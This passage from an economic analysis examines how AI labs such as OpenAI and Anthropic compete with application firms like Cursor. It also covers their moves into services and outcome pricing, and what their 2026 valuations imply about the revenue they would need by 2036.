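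Anthropic's models are still available in Grok Build even though SpaceX trains a rival to Claude. This seems inconsistent with Kaplan's remark about OpenAI. One difference is that Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, so each company needs something from the other.

### What a lab can learn from its customers' products

Application firms worry that a lab will study their traffic and copy their best features. Hydari and Muzaffar note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude business and API data from training by default. This protection is weaker when employees use personal accounts or a small company accepts terms that allow training.

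Even without training on the data, a lab can see which outside tools its agents use most and where those tools fail. Hydari and Muzaffar add that outsiders can hardly check whether a lab is only doing ordinary monitoring of a service or also learning from it. They give no example of a lab breaking its terms this way, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

A lab learns much more about how its models are used when it owns the application. Through the API, it receives a request and returns code, but may not learn whether the programmer kept it. With Claude Code, Anthropic sees whether the tests passed and, where users permit it, gets training data. A successful independent tool such as Cursor also has data that its model suppliers lack, and could use it to train its own models.

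### How application firms respond

Training its own model frees an application firm from paying a lab's margin, but it adds a fixed cost. Suppose a firm spends B a year on model access, and its own model would replace a fraction s of that at a yearly cost of F for training and running it. The project pays if

s × B > F

With F at $300 million and s at one half, the firm needs to spend more than $600 million a year on access. Few application firms are that large. Cursor probably was, and it offers a model called Composer as well as Grok. In July, before the takeover closed, it had also released Grok 4.5, built with SpaceX's AI business (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Cursor (2026) mainly attributed the sale to its need for computing power, saying that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

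Open-weight models give application firms a cheaper option. Suppose the firm in the earlier example can get an equally good open model for 30. The lab then can't charge more than 30 for its own model. The firm charges 65, sells 35 units and earns 1,225, while the lab earns only 350. The firm could also survive if the lab sold an application at 60, since matching that price would leave it 30 on each sale. The lab would have to cut its application's price close to 30 to leave the firm with little margin.

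Open models are often good enough for only some of the work, so application firms use routing, in which software chooses a model for each step. A coding tool might send searches and small edits to an open model and difficult planning to Claude. At Menlo's average prices per million tokens, $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, a firm that moves 70 per cent of its tokens from closed to open models cuts its bill by 57 per cent. The labs can also route work from their expensive models to their cheap ones, but they are less likely to send it to a competitor.

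Application firms can also make it easier to leave the labs' products. Grok Build imports a programmer's Claude Code settings and can continue earlier sessions from both Claude Code and Codex. It has also kept Cursor's harness, which Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits with making Cursor popular. It is less clear whether users will trust a model-neutral tool that belongs to a lab, because SpaceX now has an incentive to favour its own models, as Cursor's customers might once have feared OpenAI would.

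### Engineers, results and ownership

Outside coding, labs have started to sell labour along with their models. Forward-deployed engineers work with a customer to connect a model to its systems and adapt it to its work. Peterson reports that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 of these engineers by the end of 2027. That is $10,000 each, enough for a course but far less than a salary. Anthropic presumably expects to recover the money through more use of Claude.

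In May 2026 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, a separate services business that it controls and mostly owns. That month Anthropic also announced a services company, with Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. According to press reports that Peterson cites, outside investors in OpenAI's company get a minimum return of 17.5 per cent, and OpenAI guarantees that they can sell their stakes after five years. If the business performs poorly, OpenAI may therefore have to make up the difference, but the public terms are too incomplete to estimate how much.

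Services increase revenue faster than profit. Suppose a lab makes a profit of $40 on the $100 a customer pays for model access. If the customer pays another $200 for engineers and the lab makes $20 on that, its revenue triples, its profit rises by half, and its margin falls from 40 to 20 per cent. Services businesses can get very large. The consulting firm Accenture generated $10.9 billion of cash after buying equipment in its 2025 financial year, about as much as OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

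A lab can also charge by result. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed licensing, intellectual-property agreements and outcome pricing for scientific work. If a model helps to discover a valuable drug, the tokens might cost the drug company a tiny fraction of what the drug earns, so the lab could make more by charging for the result.

A royalty may be worth less than it sounds. A 2 per cent royalty on a drug with sales of $1 billion a year would pay the lab $20 million a year, or $200 million over ten years. But if sales begin only after ten years of trials, and nine in ten such drugs fail, the royalty is worth about $4.7 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. A lab that could charge $5 million for the tokens would do slightly better by taking the money now.

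Drug companies would also need a reason to agree to royalties. If three labs offer models of similar quality and charge only for tokens, none can easily demand a share of a drug's sales as well. Royalties, like high API prices, depend on few labs having comparable models, unless the lab also contributes something else, such as its own scientists or money for the trials.

Existing scientific partnerships offer little evidence that labs can get such terms. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to propose experiments, ran them in Ginkgo's automated laboratory, and reported a 40 per cent cut in the cost of producing one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product derived from the work, but neither company has disclosed any royalty or ownership share for OpenAI. The robotics company Figure left its partnership with OpenAI because it wanted models developed specifically for its robots. Peterson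 sees this as a limit on the value labs can capture, since a company whose product needs constant changes to the model may prefer to build the model itself.

Anthropic has gone further by bringing some of the work in-house, buying the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio in 2026, reportedly for $400 million. A lab that owns a discovery keeps all of the profit but also bears the cost of trials, regulatory approval and manufacturing. Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off from Google DeepMind, has taken on these risks with its own drug candidates.

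Third, a lab can take a stake in companies that use its model. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns service businesses. A stake can reduce the double-margin problem. If the lab in the earlier example owned half of the application firm, its most profitable price for access would fall from 60 to 47. The application firm would then lower its own price from 80 to 73, and total profit would rise from 1,200 to about 1,420. OpenAI would earn money from Thrive through payments to shareholders or by selling its stake. It has not published enough to show whether the investment has been profitable.

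### Is coding a guide to other fields?

Coding suited the labs unusually well. The tests that let an agent check its own work also help to train the model, since a lab can automatically reward it for code that passes. Programmers often choose their own tools. The labs also employ many programmers, who use the product every day and report problems to the people who make it.

Menlo explains where AI spending has gone in a similar way, arguing that agents do best where they can take actions, learn a workflow and verify the result. Hydari and Muzaffar, who stress accountability, make the point more precisely for individual tasks. They argue that a specialist firm becomes a replaceable component wherever a result is easy to check and the customer can take responsibility for it. One company's software can include some tasks that meet both conditions and others that don't. A clinic can easily check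 whether an agent copied the right date from a referral letter, but a wrong diagnosis may not come to light for years.

However, automatic checking can't be the whole explanation. Menlo's figures suggest that labs also received most of what companies spent on chatbots and assistants, even though software can't test whether a memo is persuasive. Employees often choose these tools themselves, as programmers do, and many already knew ChatGPT from home. In data science, agents write code they can test, yet incumbents receive most of the AI spending, probably because they already store the data. Who chooses the tool and who holds the data seem to matter at least as much as whether a machine can check the work.

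The labs are therefore more likely to repeat their success in research, document drafting and other work that employees can do with a general assistant than in payroll or hospital records. Healthcare will be an early test, since Menlo counts it among the markets that the labs target most, and companies spent $3.7 billion there on AI products from firms other than the labs. The labs are investing in engineers and services companies, which suggests that they don't expect a better model to be enough in such fields.

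The independents' current lead in a field is weak evidence that they will keep it. In 2025, independents and incumbents together still had nearly four fifths of the coding market, but they lost most of that share within a year of agents becoming reliable enough to work alone.

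## What company valuations assume about future profits

Anthropic made a small operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 and OpenAI made a very large one, yet in November investors valued the two companies at about $2.75 trillion together. They are paying for future profits, and the valuations imply how large those profits would have to be, and therefore how much of the world's AI spending the companies would have to collect.

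### From a price to the profit that would justify it

The formula for software shares, value = next year's profit ÷ (r − g), also works in reverse. Suppose an investor wants a return r of 10 per cent a year and expects profit to grow at a rate g of 2 per cent. A price of $1 trillion is then fair if the company earns $80 billion next year. If it earns nothing for ten years, it has to earn more later to make up for the wait. Its profit in year eleven has to be

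$80 billion × 1.10¹⁰ = $207 billion

If the company keeps 25 cents of every dollar of sales, it needs sales of about $830 billion that year.

For the price to be fair, sales would have to reach $830 billion. This isn't a forecast, and the people who bought the shares may have had other numbers in mind. If $830 billion is unrealistic, either the price is too high or the investors will accept a lower return.

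### Peterson's calculation

Peterson applied this method to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, allowing for growing sales and early losses. The calculation uses free cash flow instead of profit, and solves this equation for R_T, the revenue needed in year T:

λP = Σ [R₀ × (R_T ÷ R₀)^(t/T) × m_t ÷ (1 + r)^t] + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) ÷ [(r − g) × (1 + r)^T]

The sum runs from year 1 to year T, and the symbols mean:

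- **P:** the company's valuation.
- **λ:** the fraction of P that investors pay for the business itself, as opposed to its cash, for example.
- **R₀:** annual revenue at the start.
- **m_t:** the cash margin in year t, meaning free cash flow as a share of revenue. It changes in equal steps from m₀ to m_T.
- **r:** the yearly return that investors want, also called the discount rate.
- **g:** the yearly growth of cash flow after year T.
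- **q:** the weight given to cash flow after year T, where 1 counts it in full.

The sum adds up the cash from the first T years, and the last term covers the cash from all later years. Only P and R₀ come from the companies, and the other inputs are assumptions. For P, Peterson used the spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. For R₀, he used starting revenues of $24 billion and $47 billion a year, respectively. In the reference case, T is ten years, r is 15 per cent, the margin rises from −10 to 25 per cent, g is 2 per cent, and λ and q are both 1.

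| Case | OpenAI, year-ten revenue | Anthropic, year-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
| Final margin of 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Both of these changes | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Negative cash flow for five years | $1,440 billion | $1,634 billion |
| Later cash flow counted at half (q = 0.5) | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |

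In the reference case, OpenAI would have to grow by 49 per cent a year for ten years, and Anthropic by 41 per cent. With both favourable changes, the rates fall to 31 per cent for OpenAI and 23 per cent for Anthropic.

The discount rate matters more than the margin because most of the cash arrives late. In the reference case, OpenAI's free cash flow reaches $330 billion in year ten. All the cash after that is worth $2.59 trillion at the end of year ten but only $640 billion today, because discounting at 15 per cent a year for ten years divides it by about four. That $640 billion is 75 per cent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, and the equivalent share for Anthropic is 74 per cent. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the same OpenAI cash would be worth $1.62 trillion today.

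The choice between a 10 and a 15 per cent discount rate depends partly on how likely the lab is to survive. An investor who wants a 10 per cent return, but sees a 4.3 per cent chance each year that the lab becomes worthless, should discount the cash from a successful lab at 15 per cent. That yearly risk compounds to a 36 per cent chance of failure over ten years, which doesn't seem too high for a company whose customers can leave within months.

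Early losses matter less, though the assumed starting margin of −10 per cent matches neither company, because Anthropic's operations already generate cash and OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter exceeded its revenue. The Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI expected a total cash deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. When Peterson included that deficit in the first five years, OpenAI's requirement rose from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion, or from $347 billion to $443 billion on the favourable assumptions.

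Doubling starting revenue lowers the reference requirements by only 2 to 3 per cent. The labs' rapid growth since the spring has therefore barely changed those requirements, but the labs now start from much higher revenue.

### The prices of November 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering raised $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, up from the $81.3 billion first reported. About $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

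The offer price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and rose as high as $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

Reports of what Anthropic was worth at that close differ by about $450 billion. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives the lowest figure, $1.3 trillion, while the share count behind the $1.5 trillion figure implies $1.75 trillion. That count is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company may still have to issue, such as those for employees or holders of convertible notes. The $1.3 trillion probably leaves them out. The larger number is better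 for estimating the future profits a valuation assumes, because the people who receive those shares will own part of the profits too.

OpenAI is private and plans to list its shares in 2027. In September it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by early November.

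Peterson had also tested higher valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. Both turned out too high, except for Anthropic's brief peak on the first day. The two November rows below come from putting the new prices into the same equation and leaving everything else alone:

| Valuations used | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined revenue, 15% and 25% | Combined revenue, 10% and 40% |
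|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | $0.85tn | $0.97tn | $2.79tn | $0.73tn |
| November, offer price | $1.25tn | $1.50tn | $4.3tn | $1.1tn |
| November, first close | $1.25tn | $1.75tn | $4.7tn | $1.2tn |
| Peterson's higher case | $1.43tn | $2.00tn | $5.37tn | $1.41tn |

The required profit rises almost in proportion to the price. Anthropic's figure is slightly overstated because buyers also got a share of the $118 billion in cash that the company had just raised. Subtracting that cash would lower the figure by about 8 per cent. OpenAI's valuation may be too high because investors in private companies often buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. Applying the price of preferred shares to every share can overstate what the whole company is worth.

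Reuters reported in August that Anthropic forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, about twice what the steady growth path for a $1.5 trillion valuation requires by then. If the company meets that forecast, its revenue would still have to grow by about 36 per cent a year for the following eight years in the reference case. Under the favourable assumptions, it would have to grow by 15 per cent a year, a rate that large technology companies have sustained for long periods.

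### Where the revenue could come from

At the offer price, the two labs together need between $1.1 trillion and $4.3 trillion of annual revenue in about 2036. Even the lower figure is more than the combined annual sales of the business software industry (a little over $600 billion) and Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions (about $307 billion at their third-quarter rate).

Those markets will grow. If business software sales kept growing at this year's 11 per cent, they would reach about $1.7 trillion in ten years. The lower requirement would equal two thirds of that, and the higher one two and a half times as much.

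Peterson uses a wider market, everything that final customers spend on AI software and services, including finished work. Part of that spending reaches model labs, and OpenAI and Anthropic get part of what the labs receive:

joint revenue = customer spending × labs' share × the two companies' share of that

The paper uses possible totals of $2 trillion, $5 trillion and $10 trillion for 2036. The research company Gartner forecasts $1.04 trillion for 2026, though its categories don't quite match the paper's and may count some money twice. That figure would have to grow by 17 per cent a year to reach $5 trillion by 2036.

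If spending reaches $5 trillion, the two labs would have to collect 23 per cent of it to justify the November offer price under the favourable assumptions, and 86 per cent in the reference case. Their current annualised revenue of about $130 billion is an eighth of Gartner's figure. In the favourable case, they would therefore have to nearly double their share while the market grows fivefold, which is ambitious but conceivable. In the reference case, Google, every other lab and every application company would have to share the remaining 14 per cent, which is hard to believe unless the market becomes far larger than $5 trillion.

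Subscriptions can't supply much of the required revenue. In Peterson's example, OpenAI has 200 million paying consumers, four times the number it reported in February, and 100 million business seats, about eleven times as many. These subscriptions bring in only $52.8 billion a year. Even at the March valuation, API fees would have to supply another $295 billion or, in the reference case, $1.27 trillion.

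The median business in Ramp's spending data spends $16.32 per employee a month on AI. If all of that went to OpenAI, it would take 1.5 billion employees to produce the $295 billion a year and 6.5 billion, more people than the world employs, to produce the $1.27 trillion. But the median among the heaviest-spending 1 per cent of businesses is $10,200 per employee a month, and at that rate 2.4 million employees would be enough for the smaller amount and 10.4 million for the larger. Whether OpenAI can reach either amount therefore depends heavily on whether ordinary companies come to spend like today's heaviest users.

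Taking money from software firms wouldn't be enough either, since the whole industry's current sales fall short of the lower requirement. The labs would need money now spent on labour, or customers who pay for work that nobody does today. Suppose an agent does work that would cost $60,000 a year in wages, and the labs can keep a quarter of the saving, or $15,000, under competition. Agents would have to do the work of 75 million such jobs for the labs to collect $1.1 trillion, and 285 million for them to collect $4.3 trillion.

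A lab could take more of what customers spend by doing the whole job itself, as the labs' new services companies are meant to. But it would also need more revenue to justify its valuation, because services leave less cash from each dollar of sales. Accenture's cash flow after buying equipment was 15.6 per cent of revenue in its 2025 financial year, against 34.5 per cent at the software company ServiceNow. If the labs' final margin were 15 per cent instead of 25, the combined revenue they need to justify the spring valuations would rise from $2.79 trillion to $4.85 trillion. The favourable case's 40 per cent margin looks generous, because it is higher than ServiceNow's, and ServiceNow doesn't have to train frontier models.

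### Why a high price is weak evidence of value capture

The November prices could be this high because investors expect the labs to keep most of the gains from AI, or for several other reasons.

A company's price averages over very different possible futures. Suppose Anthropic has a one in ten chance of being worth $10 trillion, perhaps because AI systems learn to improve themselves, and is otherwise worth $500 billion. The average is $1.45 trillion, close to the offer price. An investor could sensibly pay that while believing there is a 90 per cent chance that the company will be worth about a third as much. Peterson's equation turns the average into a single growth path, which may be one that no investor expects.

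Anthropic's shares are also scarce, because the company and its shareholders sold the public only about 6 per cent of the fully diluted total. An analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) thought that some buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. The same article cites an estimate that index funds, which have to buy whatever their index contains, could account for up to 30 per cent of the shares offered by the end of the year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, though he has a reason to say so because he is preparing to sell such shares. If scarcity explains much of the price of Anthropic's shares, the price should fall as more of them reach the market.

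Anthropic's first day of trading suggests how imprecise its share price is. Its fully diluted value fell by about $325 billion between the day's high and the close, which in the reference case lowers the revenue it needs in year ten by roughly $500 billion. Shares in general were falling that day on worries about AI, but investors probably didn't learn enough about Anthropic's 2036 sales in a few hours to justify such a change.

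Suppliers may pay more for a lab's shares than other investors would, because they also profit from its orders. This probably affected the price less in the public offering than in earlier private rounds, since suppliers provided 22 per cent of the money in November and other investors paid the same price.

Other companies' share prices also leave it unclear who will capture the value of generative AI. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) built an index of AI use from 380 trillion tokens of OpenRouter data and measured how closely each listed company's share price moved with it. Shares that moved most closely with the index later earned higher returns, and buying them while betting against those that moved least closely gained 0.64 per cent a week. The effect was large for use of closed models and for paying users, but absent for open-weight models. It also extended to consumer-facing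 and capital-heavy companies outside technology.

That could mean companies that use AI are gaining from it as well as companies that sell it. But the higher returns may only compensate investors for holding shares that would fall sharply if AI use slowed. Returns also depend on how results compare with expectations, so a company's shares can do very well in a given year even if it keeps only a small part of AI's gains.

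A lab's valuation covers only what is left for its owners after it pays its suppliers, and some of those owners are cloud companies. Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent in OpenAI would be worth around $340 billion at the November price. Part of the revenue needed to justify the labs' valuations would also go to their suppliers. If the two labs had revenue of $4.3 trillion a year and spent 48 per cent of it on computing, as Anthropic did in the second quarter, suppliers would receive about $2 trillion a year. At Amazon's current cloud margin, the suppliers would make an operating profit of nearly $800 billion, compared with free cash flow of about $1.1 trillion for the labs.
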